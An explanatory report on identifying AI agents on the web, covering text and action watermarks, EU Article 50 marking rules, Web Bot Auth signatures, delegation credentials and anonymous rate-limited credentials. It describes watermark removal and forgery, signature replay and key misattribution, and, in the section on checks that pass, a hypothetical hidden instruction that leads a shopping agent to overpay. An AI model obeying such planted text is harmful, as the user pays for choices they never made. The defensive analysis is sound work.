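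A redesigned test with forty-digit numbers found a large shift in Claude Fable 5.1 and almost none in two Claude models that Anthropic did not yet list as marked. But Fable refused 44 per cent of the requests, and its refusals clustered around particular digits, which broke the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance. An unmarked model from another developer also showed a shift of the same size, so Desyatirikov called the result inconclusive. After Anthropic later marked the two comparison models, one of them began to show a matching shift with no refusals, which makes a watermark the likelier explanation. Even so, a skilled auditor needed thousands of responses to gather this evidence, and a relying party with a single email has to trust what the provider says.

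### Removing a mark and forging one

An agent's text can pass for a person's if somebody removes the watermark. A forged watermark can make a person's text pass for an agent's, or get one provider blamed for another's output. A scheme may resist one of these attacks and not the other.

Early analysis suggested that watermarks would be hard to remove. Kirchenbauer and colleagues considered a 1,000-token text in which every token was green. Changing one token can turn both it and the next token red, so an attacker who knew the key and changed 200 tokens could turn at most 400 red. The text would still have a z-score of 6.3.

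Texts in practice are shorter, and their watermarks are weaker. In the 200-token example above, suppose an editor without the key changes a quarter of the tokens at random. A token remains more likely than chance to be green only if both it and the token before it are unchanged, which is true of about 56 per cent of pairs. The green share falls from 70 to about 61 per cent, and z falls from 5.7 to about 3.2, below the threshold. Editing weakens the watermark more in schemes that use several previous tokens, because changing one token disturbs the scores of several tokens after it.

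Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reported OpenAI's own figures for its detector, which catches about 80 per cent of 200-token passages before editing and 17 per cent after a quarter of the words change. The detector's target false-positive rate is 1 per cent, much higher than the 2023 scheme's three in 100,000. At that rate, a website screening 10,000 messages written by people could expect to mistake about 100 for AI output.

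Heavy paraphrasing and translation can also remove Claude's watermark, as Anthropic acknowledges. People who run an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, control the sampling step and can leave out a watermark that works there. The mark therefore identifies agents whose providers cooperate and whose principals don't alter the text, which includes many honest agents but few of the ones a website most wants to catch.

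Forging a watermark on text of the attacker's choosing takes more skill. In 2024 Jovanović and colleagues studied "watermark stealing", in which an attacker uses a model's responses to learn to imitate its watermark. The attacker has to learn which tokens the watermark makes more likely after each possible context, so a watermark that depends on more previous tokens is harder to copy, but editing also removes it more easily. No forgery rate for the marks on Claude or ChatGPT appears to be public.

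A prankster can avoid the problem by asking the marked model to do the writing. Anthropic says that a translation by Claude carries the watermark, because Claude chooses every word. The prankster could have Claude translate an angry letter, then send it to the theatre in Ruth's name. A detector would correctly show that Claude was involved, but not who sent the letter. The watermark stays valid wherever somebody pastes the text, unlike an agent's answer to a credential check, which a random number ties to one occasion.

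Publishing the key would let anyone check for the mark, but also let anyone produce it. Providers can avoid this by running the detector themselves and answering queries, which lets them decide who can use it.

### Marking choices instead of words

An agent that writes almost nothing still chooses which link to open, which tool to call and which of several suitable seats to take. Researchers have begun to watermark these actions as they would a model's tokens, using a key to influence the choice when several options would do.

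Agent Guide, by Huang and colleagues, resembles the green list. According to the survey of the field in *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents* (2026), the method prompts the model for the probability of each high-level behaviour on a short list, then uses the key to choose which of those probabilities to raise. The same survey covers ActHook, which teaches a model to insert extra actions when it sees a secret phrase. The phrase is placed in a small part of the training data, so ActHook is better suited to showing that someone trained a model on marked examples than to identifying an agent on a website.

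In *AgentMark* (2026), the agent lists its possible next steps with a probability for each, and the watermark key controls only how it draws from the list. Over many draws, each step comes up as often as it would without the watermark, which avoids small distortions that could add up over a long task. The pattern of draws can carry an identifier several bits long.

The verifier needs a detailed record of the agent's steps to read such a pattern. In *Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), the agent's owner records what the agent observed at each step, which actions were available, the probability of each and which one the agent took. With this record and the secret key, a verifier can recover the owner's identifier without rerunning the agent. The design suits ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, and web pages whose links, buttons and forms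 the agent can list. It relies on everyone with the key being honest, because any of them could produce evidence pointing to any registered owner.

*Semantic Behavioral Watermarking* (2026) handles paraphrase by grouping actions that mean the same thing and placing the watermark in the choice of group. It reports that the watermark resisted paraphrase and forgery on ALFWorld and on ToolBench, a collection of tasks in which a model calls software tools. It also reports that the choices can carry only a limited amount of information, and that in some settings tuning cannot remove this limit.

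That limit is severe for a short errand. If the theatre has eight equally good pairs of seats and a key decides which pair Ruth's agent takes, a person would pick the same pair by chance one time in eight. It would take five such choices to bring the risk of a false alarm down to three in 100,000, and buying two tickets may involve only one. The theatre would also need the key and the owner's record of the other options. Action watermarks therefore do little for a website that must decide within a second whether to serve a visitor, but they are more promising for an owner who wants to show from a long log that a particular agent carried out a task.

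### The case for labelling clicks and requests

If a watermark can't fit into a web request, the provider can label the request instead. In *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50*, a policy brief for the research organisation GovAI, Chan (2025) argued that Article 50(2) probably already required this.

The article requires providers of systems that generate synthetic content to mark the systems' "outputs", but it does not define that word. Chan pointed out that the AI Act's definition of an AI system includes decisions that can influence "physical or virtual environments" among its examples of outputs. A purchase fits that description. The list is open, because the words "such as" introduce the examples, and many agents' actions exist as text anyway. Chan accepted that this reading needs a limit, since the scores a model gives to candidate tokens are also outputs and nobody would benefit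 from marking them. The test should be whether a mark is useful and feasible.

Chan's main example of where labels would be useful was social media. Agents that like and share political posts can make an opinion look popular, and people may adjust their views to match. A label would let a platform filter this activity or measure its effects. If the label also contained the provider's name and a pseudonym for the user, the platform could report abuse to the provider, which could stop that user without revealing who they were.

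The label could be as simple as a line reading "AI_generated: True" in the data that accompanies a web request. Anyone could add that line, so Chan argued that the provider should sign it, citing Article 50(2)'s requirement that marks be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable".

Chan acknowledged several weaknesses. Someone can delete the line containing the label without changing the action, even if the label is signed. A platform may receive the label and never show it to its users. People may ignore it, as they ignore browser warnings, or distrust accurate content because an AI produced it. Once most online activity comes from AI, people will learn little from knowing that something is AI-generated. They will want to know whose agent was acting, which Article 50 does not require the mark to show.

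Chan thinks a watermark would work no better, because web requests are short and must follow exact formats. A watermark also can't hold enough data for a digital signature. A common type takes 512 bits, while a single choice between two equally good words can carry at most one bit.

Chan's best answer to deletion is that recipients can insist on a label. Someone might set their phone to reject calls that lack a verified label from a known contact. An agent that stripped its label would then lose access. This works only if enough honest agents carry labels, since a theatre that turned away every unlabelled visitor today would lose most of its customers. Chan hoped that a legal duty would get labelling started.

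### What the EU decided

The European Commission rejected Chan's reading of the law eight months later in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which also interpret Article 50(1). Under these guidelines, agents can fall under Article 50(2), but only when an action results in audio, images, video or text that people can perceive. Web requests, browser actions and intermediate steps such as the model's reasoning do not count. The guidelines also exclude source code, very short outputs such as single words, and messages that pass only between machines.

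The Commission reasons that the rule is meant to help people tell AI content from other content. People don't read web requests, so they won't mistake them for human writing. This reasoning makes sense for Ruth's tickets but works poorly for Chan's example. A "like" is a browser action, so it appears to need no mark, even though its whole effect comes from the total people see under the post.

Ruth's agent might produce all of the following in one evening.

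| Output | Duty to mark under Article 50(2) | Could a watermark work? |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic speech on the phone | Yes, with a possible exemption for live speech | Yes, with an audio watermark |
| Request that buys the seats | No | No, because the format is fixed |
| A 15-word note to the box office | In principle, but the Code of Practice exempts it | No, because it is too short |
| A 300-word email asking for a refund | Yes | Usually, unless someone rewrites it |
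| Messages to another agent that no person sees | No | Only if they are long and free in wording |

The exemption for live speech applies only if the other person knows they are hearing an AI, nobody records or passes on the speech, and marking is technically infeasible. It would not cover a call to a restaurant that records its calls.

The Code of Practice, which the European Commission announced on 10 June in *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), contains the detailed instructions for providers. The Code is voluntary, but about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. Providers that do not sign must show regulators that their own methods are good enough.

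Because no single technique meets the legal standard, the Code generally requires two layers of marking. One option combines signed metadata, which can hold detailed information but is easy to strip, with a watermark, which holds little information but stays with the content. Free-form text can't carry metadata once someone copies it, so the Code requires only one technique for it. Text under 200 tokens needs no watermark, though the Code allows for a lower limit as the technology improves. Most of what an agent types into a form or a chat window is well below 200 tokens.

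Providers must also supply a detector, which in principle must be free. The European Commission says that people who may encounter the content should have access to a means of detection, and that a mark without a detector does not satisfy the law. Anthropic's detector for text is in private preview, so an ordinary box office cannot use it yet. By 2 February 2027, signatories' watermark detectors must work together, so that a person can check a text without trying each provider's tool.

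Article 50(2) has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had a grace period until 2 December 2026, shorter than the delay to 2 February 2027 that the EU was considering when Chan wrote. According to the European Commission, content generated before August 2026 does not need to be marked retroactively.

The guidelines also limit what these marks may contain. The European Commission says that providers should not process information about the creator to mark content, because marking concerns how content was made, not who made it. Chan's pseudonymous user tag would be hard to justify under that rule, even though the Commission expects the same agent to tell a receptionist whom it represents. Anthropic has built its watermark accordingly, so it contains nothing that points to a user. The theatre could learn from the watermark in a long email that Claude probably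 helped write it, but not that Ruth sent it.

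## How does an agent prove who runs it?

The theatre wants to know who is visiting before it sells any seats. The simplest clue is the user-agent string, a line of text that a program sends to identify itself. The agent that opens web pages for ChatGPT's users identifies itself as ChatGPT-User, and Anthropic's equivalent uses Claude-User. The string is the weakest persistent mark because any sender can copy it.

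### How often bots use false names

A bot can gain from using another bot's name because many websites have a robots.txt file, which asks bots to avoid some or all pages but often gives search engines such as Google more freedom. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) looked for impostors in 40 days of traffic to their institution's websites. They had noticed that nearly all the traffic under a well-known bot's name usually comes from one network, so when one network sent at least 90 per cent of it, they treated requests from other networks as probably from impostors. This method flagged 33 of 9,103 requests under the name of Google's crawler (0.4 per cent) and 381 of 15,132 under the name of Baidu's (2.5 per cent).

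Kim and colleagues could not prove that these requests were false, since a company may also use a second network. The true rate was probably higher than they measured, because the institution filtered out suspected impostors before their visits reached the logs.

Watanabe and Nakayashiki's *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?* (2026) provides newer figures that cover AI agents. They analysed four weeks of traffic to Glasp, a site they co-founded that publishes summaries of YouTube videos. Cloudflare, which sells bot detection, marked each request as verified or unverified. It failed to verify 0.4 per cent of requests under the name GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, and every request under the name Perplexity-User.

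An unverified request can still come from the agent it names. About half of the ChatGPT-User requests were unverified, but nearly all of these came from the network that the site had listed for that agent. They also matched the verified requests almost one to one, so they were probably second log entries for the same visits. Only 1 per cent of ChatGPT-User requests were both unverified and from an unlisted network, compared with 99 per cent of Perplexity-User requests. Watanabe and Nakayashiki could not tell whether Perplexity's own agents or somebody else had sent those Perplexity-User requests.

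These studies suggest that impostors send a small share of the traffic under most well-known names. But each study covers a single organisation's websites, and nobody appears to have measured their share across the web.

Many sites already check an agent's name against the network addresses that its provider publishes. This helps to explain a result in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, which tested 4,705 popular sites with the same software from the same address, changing only the user-agent string. About one site in five refused a self-declared AI agent, while only 5.7 per cent refused an unknown research bot. The researchers then had Anthropic's genuine fetcher, which uses a published address, try 180 pages that had refused their imitation of Claude-User. The fetcher received 77 per cent of them and declined to open another 14 per cent, while the sites blocked only 2 per cent. Most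 of these sites therefore accepted Claude-User but refused a visitor that couldn't prove it was Claude-User.

IP address checks work best for large providers. Blocks of dedicated addresses are expensive and may come with a bad reputation from a previous owner. Small providers usually rent servers from a cloud company and share its addresses with many other customers.

### Buying the tickets with Web Bot Auth

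Web Bot Auth replaces the address check with a digital signature. Thibault Meunier of Cloudflare and Sandor Major of Google are writing the specification for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Under the scheme that Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe, Ruth's ticket purchase would go as follows:

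1. **The provider publishes a key.** Long before the purchase, it puts its public key in a directory, a small file at a fixed location on its own domain.
2. **The agent signs.** As it prepares a request to the theatre, its software signs a short text. This text includes the theatre's domain name or the full address of the page, the location of the provider's directory, and a fingerprint of the public key. It also includes the time of signing and an expiry time, which should be no more than 24 hours later.
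3. **The agent sends the request.** Three extra headers carry the signature, a list of what it covers, and the location of the directory.
4. **The theatre fetches the key.** Its server downloads the directory over an encrypted connection, unless it already has a recent copy, and uses the fingerprint to find the right key.
5. **The theatre checks.** The server rebuilds the signed text from the request it received and tests the signature against it. The test fails if the agent signed for a different website, and the server also rejects a signature that has expired.
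6. **The theatre decides.** It now knows which directory vouches for the visitor, and it can admit, slow down or block everything that comes under that directory.

In step 4, the server has to check that the key is listed in the directory the request names. A reseller could sign with its own key but name OpenAI's directory. If the server already had the reseller's key from elsewhere and looked it up by fingerprint alone, it would accept the signature and attribute the visit to OpenAI. OpenAI could not stop this by changing its keys, because the server would not check OpenAI's directory.

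The minimum signature is too weak for a purchase because it can cover the theatre's domain without covering the page, the type of request or the contents of the order. Anyone who captured the signature while the agent was viewing the seating plan could, before it expired, attach it to an order for different seats. Encryption makes this difficult for strangers, but the companies that relay traffic for websites can see the headers that carry the signature. A careful provider therefore has its agent sign the page address, the type of request and a digest of the order (a short code computed from its contents).

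The theatre can also refuse a request and ask the agent to sign again, including a random number the theatre has chosen. Web Bot Auth can therefore work as a persistent mark, if the agent signs every request, or as on-demand verification, if the theatre asks for a signature only at the checkout.

### Standards status and adoption

Web Bot Auth is not yet an official standard. An IETF working group adopted the draft on 1 September 2026 and aims to make it one. The current version expires on 5 March 2027, as IETF drafts do after six months, and its details may change before then.

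Companies have deployed the scheme without waiting for the standard. In *The age of agents*, Cloudflare named ChatGPT agent, Block's Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser as the first agents it would recognise by their signatures. According to Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory*, Amazon's AgentCore Browser, a service businesses use to run their own agents, now signs requests by default, and Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai verify signatures for the websites they serve. CHEQ, which sells bot detection, reports that Shopify announced signing in May 2026 and gives signed bots higher rate limits.

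Google is more cautious. It signs only some requests from its Google-Agent and advises websites to keep checking IP addresses as well, according to *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*. It also suggests that a site that needs to respond quickly can do so before checking the signature, then penalise the sender's later requests if the check fails. That would suit a news page better than a theatre's booking site, where a fake agent could take the last seats before the check is done.

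The theatre probably won't have to write any of this software itself. Cloudflare and Akamai handle traffic for 49 per cent of the sites in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* and account for 75 per cent of the refusals. This gives the two companies considerable influence over which agents can use the web, more than any single website has.

### What the signature says about Ruth

A valid signature identifies only the provider. Meunier and Major explicitly leave out authorisation, delegation and the identity of human users. They also discourage keys that belong to one individual, because websites could use such a key to track that person.

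All of a provider's agents can therefore carry the same identifier. If Ruth and the reseller both use ChatGPT, the theatre receives one basket from Ruth and four hundred from the reseller, all with valid OpenAI signatures. It could limit the number of tickets it sells to ChatGPT agents, but that would also turn away genuine customers.

During its public preview, Amazon's AgentCore Browser signed its requests with the service's own key, so a website could recognise Amazon's platform but not the company whose agent was using it. According to Cloudflare, Amazon plans to give each customer its own key once the protocol matures. A website could then tell one company's agents from another's, but it still wouldn't know which person had sent an agent.

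Adding more signatures does not solve this. Meunier and Major give the example of an agent using a remote browser, where the agent signs the request and the browser's operator signs it again. The signatures let the website confirm that the browser forwarded a request with the agent's signature on it, but they don't show that the agent authorised the browser to act for it or that a person authorised the agent.

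### Credentials for delegated authority

A delegation credential can show what the agent's principal has authorised it to do. A simple example is the bank's signed statement that Ruth's agent may spend up to 200 euros. The statement could also restrict the agent to buying two theatre tickets and expire at six o'clock on Friday. The theatre then knows the limits of the agent's authority without having to learn Ruth's name.

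The bank's credential is bound to the agent's secret key, so someone who copied the credential would also need the key to use it. *Towards an Agent-First Web* proposes a simpler form, a header with a token that links the agent to its user's existing account. The agent could then read a newspaper Ruth subscribes to without giving her personal details. But the proposal uses a *bearer token*, which works for anyone who holds it, including someone who copied it.

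*AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a version that does not depend on a single provider's platform. Each agent has an identifier on a blockchain, where anyone can look up its public key. Issuers sign credentials about the agent, which it can take from one platform to another. In trials on an Ethereum test network, delays lasted seconds and blockchain fees stayed below one dollar.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, applies delegation to shopping through signed statements called *mandates*. If Ruth is at her screen, the agent fills a basket and she signs a cart mandate for the exact seats and price. If she wants the agent to buy without her, for instance when tickets go on sale at midnight, she signs an intent mandate in advance that sets conditions such as a maximum price and a deadline. A payment mandate shows the card network and her bank that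 an agent was involved and whether she was present. If she later disputes the charge, the theatre and the bank can compare the purchase with what she signed.

Visa has its own scheme, Trusted Agent Protocol, and Mastercard has Agent Pay. Akamai groups both with Web Bot Auth as attempts to let websites verify automated visitors.

Delegation gets harder when one agent hires another. Ruth's agent might pass the purchase to a specialist ticket agent, which might use a third agent to pay. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) explains that each step must narrow the authority passed on. If Ruth allowed 200 euros and her agent passes on 120, the ticket agent can't authorise a payment of 150. The theatre would have to check every link back to Ruth to be sure that no agent had exceeded its limit. OAuth, the standard behind many "log in with" buttons, handles one such step well, but Otsuka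 and colleagues found no deployed standard for checking a chain of several steps.

The first step is to treat each agent as having its own identity. According to industry figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 22 per cent of organisations do this, and 46 per cent run agents on shared keys. If ten agents use one key, nobody can tell from the records which of them placed an order.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun work on the problem. Its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on agent identity with five focus areas, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The concept paper still offered no implementation guidance when Otsuka and colleagues surveyed the field in April, so a theatre that wanted to accept delegated credentials could not have used it to decide which format to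 support or which checks to make.

### How things go wrong when every check passes

The most direct attack is to steal the secret key. Web Bot Auth has no way to revoke a key immediately. The provider can delete the public key from its directory, but a website continues to accept it until the website's own copy of the directory expires, which takes up to a day in Meunier and Major's example. If the directory is unreachable, websites have to keep their old copy, because otherwise a technical fault at the provider would lock out all its agents. A stolen key can remain usable for longer during such an outage.

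The damage from a stolen key depends on whose key it is. A thief with a provider's key can pose as any of the provider's agents on any website that accepts its signatures. With the key to Ruth's delegated credential, the thief can spend at most 200 euros, and only until Friday evening.

An attacker who can influence the agent may not need a key. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a credential verifying what an agent is can't guarantee how it will behave. Suppose a review page contains hidden text that instructs AI agents to choose the most expensive seats available. Ruth's agent obeys and pays 190 euros when there were good seats for 60. The provider's and the bank's signatures are both valid, and the price is within the limit.

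Websites already try to steer agents in milder ways. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* found about 70 sites with a public file that instructs AI models how to describe the site, which of its pages to prefer over other sources, or which of its products to recommend. These instructions influenced the answers of every model the researchers tested, even when they had told it to treat web content as untrusted.

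With Google's cart mandate, Ruth would probably notice the 190-euro seats before signing, but an intent mandate would let the purchase through. Xu and colleagues propose that the website also challenge the agent to show that its current state, such as its context and workload, matches what it claims. They point out that an agent with a genuine identity can still lie about its abilities to win work from other agents.

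A third gap is agents that work inside the user's own browser. If Ruth is logged in to the theatre's website and lets an agent take over the window, its requests come from her computer with her browser's user-agent string and her login, so the theatre sees a returning customer. Wang and colleagues note that a voluntary scheme such as Web Bot Auth misses agents that do not identify themselves. The provider could have the agent sign its requests from Ruth's machine, but it would then have to keep a secret key there, where malicious software could copy it more easily than in a data centre.

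The theatre can't treat the missing signature as a warning either. Most web traffic is unsigned, and Meunier and Major stress that a missing signature doesn't show whether the sender is a human or a bot.

Finally, the issuer may be careless or dishonest. If a thief talks the bank's helpdesk into resetting Ruth's password, the bank may sign a credential for the thief's agent, and every later check will succeed. Xu and colleagues assume in their security argument that the issuer does its job correctly. Web Bot Auth involves even less checking, because anyone who controls a domain can publish a key there. A reseller could register a respectable-sounding domain, sign every request correctly and move to a new domain when websites begin to block it.

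### The price of an impersonation

Each method makes some kinds of spoofing more expensive and leaves others almost free.

| What the theatre checks | Posing as a known provider's agent | Posing as an agent that Ruth authorised |
|---|---|---|
| User-agent string | Copy a line of text | Type "Ruth" |
| String and network address | Send traffic from the provider's addresses | Use the same provider and type "Ruth" |
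| Web Bot Auth signature | Steal the provider's key, or reuse a captured signature before it expires | Use the same provider and type "Ruth" |
| Delegation credential and the agent's answer to a random number | The credential does not prove the provider | Steal the credential and the agent's key, or deceive the issuer |

The reseller can send four hundred false user-agent strings for free. Signatures prevent it from posing as OpenAI, but it can buy a ChatGPT subscription and send agents with genuine OpenAI signatures. OpenAI would then have the reseller's account and payment records, and the theatre could ask OpenAI to act on them.

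Delegated credentials could make things much harder still for the reseller. If the theatre required one from a different bank customer for every basket, the reseller would need four hundred customers willing to lend their names, or four hundred stolen credentials. But the theatre would have to recognise when two credentials came from the same customer, and businesses could use the same ability to link Ruth's purchases unless the credentials were designed to prevent it.

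None of these methods makes it harder to leave out identification. According to Staufer and colleagues, the makers of the agent BrowserUse advertise that it gets past anti-bot systems and browses "like a human". As long as the theatre also sells to visitors without credentials, the reseller can use an agent like that without forging anything.

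## Can an agent prove it is authorised without revealing whose it is?

To limit each customer to one basket, the theatre has to recognise when the same customer comes back. A fixed identifier would make this easy, but if Ruth's agent showed it everywhere, businesses could link everything the agent did for her.

Giving Ruth a different pseudonym for each business solves only part of the problem. Each business can still link her visits, and the issuer can still link her pseudonyms. If she creates them herself, no issuer can link them, but the reseller can also create four hundred and pose as that many customers.

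An *anonymous credential* lets its holder prove that they belong to an approved group without revealing which member they are. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) credits the idea to the cryptographer David Chaum, who described it in 1985. A user gets a credential from an issuer and later proves that they hold it, and nobody can link one proof to another.

The idea reached ordinary web users through Privacy Pass. According to Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, the system dates from 2018 and was meant for people using Tor, a network that hides its users' addresses. They kept running into Cloudflare's CAPTCHAs, puzzles that websites use to keep out software. With Privacy Pass, someone who solves one puzzle receives a batch of tokens and hands them over at later sites instead of solving more. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) reports that the company's systems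 now handle billions of tokens a day, mainly for services that hide people's network addresses.

### Signing a number without seeing it

A Privacy Pass token is a random number with the issuer's signature on it. If the issuer could see the number while signing, it could note who received it and recognise that person when the token was used at a website. A *blind signature* prevents this. In Chaum's illustration, the issuer signs the outside of an envelope lined with carbon paper, and the signature comes through on the slip inside.

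As a small example of the mathematical version, suppose all arithmetic uses remainders after division by 33, and the issuer's secret key lets it find cube roots. Anyone can check a cube root by cubing it, but with the roughly 600-digit numbers used in practice, only the issuer can find one.

1. **Choosing.** Ruth's agent picks a random number, say 13. Engineers call it the *nullifier*, because a site that records it cancels the token.
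2. **Blinding.** The agent picks a second random number, 2, cubes it and multiplies: 13 × 8 = 104, which leaves a remainder of 5. It sends the issuer only the 5.
3. **Signing.** The issuer checks that Ruth is entitled to a token. It then finds the cube root of 5, which is 14, and sends it back.
4. **Unblinding.** The cube root of 13 × 2³ is 2 times the cube root of 13. The agent therefore divides 14 by 2 and gets 7, which is the issuer's signature on 13.
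5. **Redemption.** The agent shows the theatre 13 and 7. The theatre cubes 7, gets 343 and finds a remainder of 13, so the signature is valid. It checks that nobody has used nullifier 13 before, lets the request through and adds 13 to its list.

The issuer saw 5 and 14, and the theatre saw 13 and 7. Comparing these numbers doesn't help them, because a nullifier of 4 blinded with 5 would also have reached the issuer as 5, and so would many other combinations. Real systems use a 32-byte nullifier and scramble it before signing, so that nobody can invent a signature and then work out a number to match.

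Cloudflare considers these tokens a poor fit for agents. For each one, the agent sends 256 bytes to the issuer and receives 256 back, so 1,000 requests add 500 kilobytes of traffic. That is manageable, but the total grows with every request.

The tokens also can't enforce a limit for each site. An agent can't safely spend one token at two sites, since the sites could match the nullifier. It therefore needs 5,000 tokens to make 100 requests at each of 50 sites, but it could spend all 5,000 at the theatre. If the theatre notices an attack, it can refuse the current request, but it can't cancel the attacker's remaining tokens. They stay valid until the issuer retires its public key, which also cancels everyone else's.

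### Two successors to the token

An IETF working group is considering two replacements, Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC) and Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT). With either one, the agent visits the issuer once and then makes many requests with what it received. Both rely on a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

An ARC credential contains a secret and a limit, such as 100. For each request, the agent computes a tag from the secret, the site's name and a number between 1 and 100 that it hasn't yet used at that site. It also proves that the tag comes from a validly issued credential. The theatre accepts the request if it hasn't received that tag before. Because the site's name goes into the calculation, the theatre's tags don't match the restaurant's, and the agent can make 100 requests at each, including several at once. But nobody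 can cancel an ARC credential early, so a malicious user can always make the full 100 requests at every site that accepts it.

An ACT credential holds a hidden balance, like a prepaid card. The agent proves that the balance is high enough without showing what it is. It writes the balance in binary, so that 12 becomes 1100, and hides each digit. It then proves that every hidden digit is a 0 or a 1 and that together they make up the balance. A negative balance can't be written this way, so an overdrawn agent can't produce the proof. The site deducts something and returns a new credential with the remaining balance, and it won't recognise that credential next time. It can deduct more for a suspicious request, or revoke the credential by returning nothing. But each request has to wait for the previous one to finish.

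Cloudflare measured both designs against the blind signatures that Privacy Pass mostly uses. The issuing times below are for 1,000 requests.

| | Single-use tokens | ARC | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server time to issue | 2.7 seconds | 0.0013 seconds | 0.0003 seconds |
| Server time to check one request | 0.04 milliseconds | 0.74 milliseconds | 1.8 milliseconds |
| Data the agent sends with each request | 300 bytes | 288 bytes | 1,867 bytes |
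| Separate limit for each site | No | Yes | Yes, if each site issues its own |
| Early cancellation | No | No | Yes |
| Several requests at once | Yes | Yes | No |

A faster kind of single-use token takes about 0.16 seconds of server time per 1,000 requests, including both issuing and checking. ARC takes 0.74 seconds and ACT takes 1.8 seconds, so the reason to adopt them is the extra control they give a site.

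Both also currently require the issuer and the site to hold the same secret key, so a credential from Cloudflare would work only at sites that use Cloudflare. Versions that anyone could check are possible but less efficient. Cloudflare also warns that anonymous credentials must withstand quantum computers before they spread widely, and it thinks researchers are close to a practical version that does.

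### A thousand users, a hundred requests an hour

Suppose Ruth's agent runs on a platform with 1,000 users, and the theatre allows each of them 100 requests an hour. Every hour, the platform confirms to the issuer that a user is entitled to a credential, and the issuer gives that user's agent an ARC credential limited to 100 requests. Cloudflare expects platforms to approve credentials honestly, because an issuer could stop trusting a platform that approved too many.

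| Party | What it learns | What the credential hides from it |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Ruth is a customer and collected a credential this hour | Where her agent uses it |
| Issuer | The platform approved one more user | Which later requests are that user's |
| Theatre | An approved user, still within the limit, sent this request | Which user it was, and whether two requests came from the same one |

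Even if the issuer and the theatre were the same company, it could not match a credential to the requests made with it. The theatre may receive up to 100,000 requests an hour from the platform, and it can't tell whether 300 of them came from three users or 300, but it knows that no credential can be used for more than 100 requests. Web Bot Auth, the signature scheme, identifies only the provider, so the theatre could use it to set only a single limit for the whole platform.

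At request 101, Ruth's agent has used every number from 1 to 100 and has to repeat one. The tag then matches one in the theatre's records, and the theatre refuses the request. Ruth also loses a little privacy, because requests beyond the limit become linkable, as Rescorla and Barnes (2026) point out in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, a proposal whose April version used ARC. The theatre learns that two requests came from the same user, but not who that user is. A well-built agent would wait for the next hour instead. With single-use tokens, the agent would have no token left for request 101, and with ACT it couldn't prove that its balance was high enough.

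Cryptographers call the group in which a user is hidden the *anonymity set*. A theatre that guesses at random who sent a request is right one time in 1,000 if the issuer has 1,000 customers, but one time in three if there are only three. It may do better than that by looking at what was requested. Suppose the other two customers are a search engine that reads every page at night and a firm that compares ticket prices across forty theatres. A request for two seats on Friday is then almost certainly Ruth's, even though the cryptography has worked perfectly.

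Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier (2026), in *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture*, suggest that software makers keep a credential switched off until enough other clients hold one like it, since holders are easier to identify in a small group. A dishonest issuer could still secretly shrink the group by signing each customer's credential with a different key. To detect this, agents need a way to check that everyone has received the same key.

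Timing can also reveal who a user is. If an agent fetches a credential only when the theatre asks for one, and answers half a second later, the theatre can guess that the newest credential belongs to this visitor. Schlesinger and colleagues advise fetching credentials in advance.

The credential protects Ruth less than the table suggests when she makes a purchase. The theatre has to link her requests within a visit, usually with a cookie, to keep track of her basket, and her card reveals her name when she pays. The credential mainly protects visits that end without a purchase, such as checking prices on Monday or reading a newspaper article. It also doesn't hide her from her own provider, which can see every page the agent opens if it runs the agent on its servers.

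### Endorsements for agents

The July 2026 version of Rescorla and Barnes's proposal is the fullest attempt to adapt this cryptography to web agents. It works in three steps:

1. **Endorsement.** The operator of an agent registers with an issuer, which checks the operator against a published policy. The policy might require a registered company, a domain name or a payment of $100. The issuer then signs an endorsement, which is an ordinary signed statement and would identify the agent if the agent showed it.
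2. **Zero-knowledge proof.** On its first visit to the theatre, the agent keeps the endorsement to itself and proves that it holds a valid one from this issuer. It also sends a nullifier computed from a secret in the endorsement, the theatre's domain name and the current time period. The theatre learns that the issuer approved the agent and that nobody has already used this endorsement at the theatre in this period.
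3. **Site-specific credential.** The theatre, or a service working for it, gives the agent an ACT credential with a usage limit. The agent presents this credential with its later requests.

The proof in the second step takes far more computing than an ACT payment, so the agent makes it only once per site in each period.

According to Rescorla and Barnes, sites can use this system to limit how often each bot makes requests, and to separate bots from people and show them different content. Sites can also admit bots by category, such as those run by non-profit organisations or those taking part in a payment scheme. All of this works even when an agent changes its network address or shares one with unrelated users.

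Sites could no longer keep allow lists or deny lists of particular bots, audit what a given bot does, or recognise their own automated services. If an agent spends Friday night probing the theatre's login page, the theatre can let its credential run out, but it can't ban that agent for the season or look up what else it did. Rescorla and Barnes intend this, because they want to limit the harm bots do without making it easy for sites to discriminate against individual bots. A site could approximate an allow list by accepting an issuer with very few customers, but that would shrink the anonymity set. Finding the person behind an agent requires a different design, in which an authority can lift the anonymity.

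A site can set different limits for different issuers, such as a generous one for an issuer that vets search engines, but all of one issuer's customers must start with the same limit because the site can't tell them apart.

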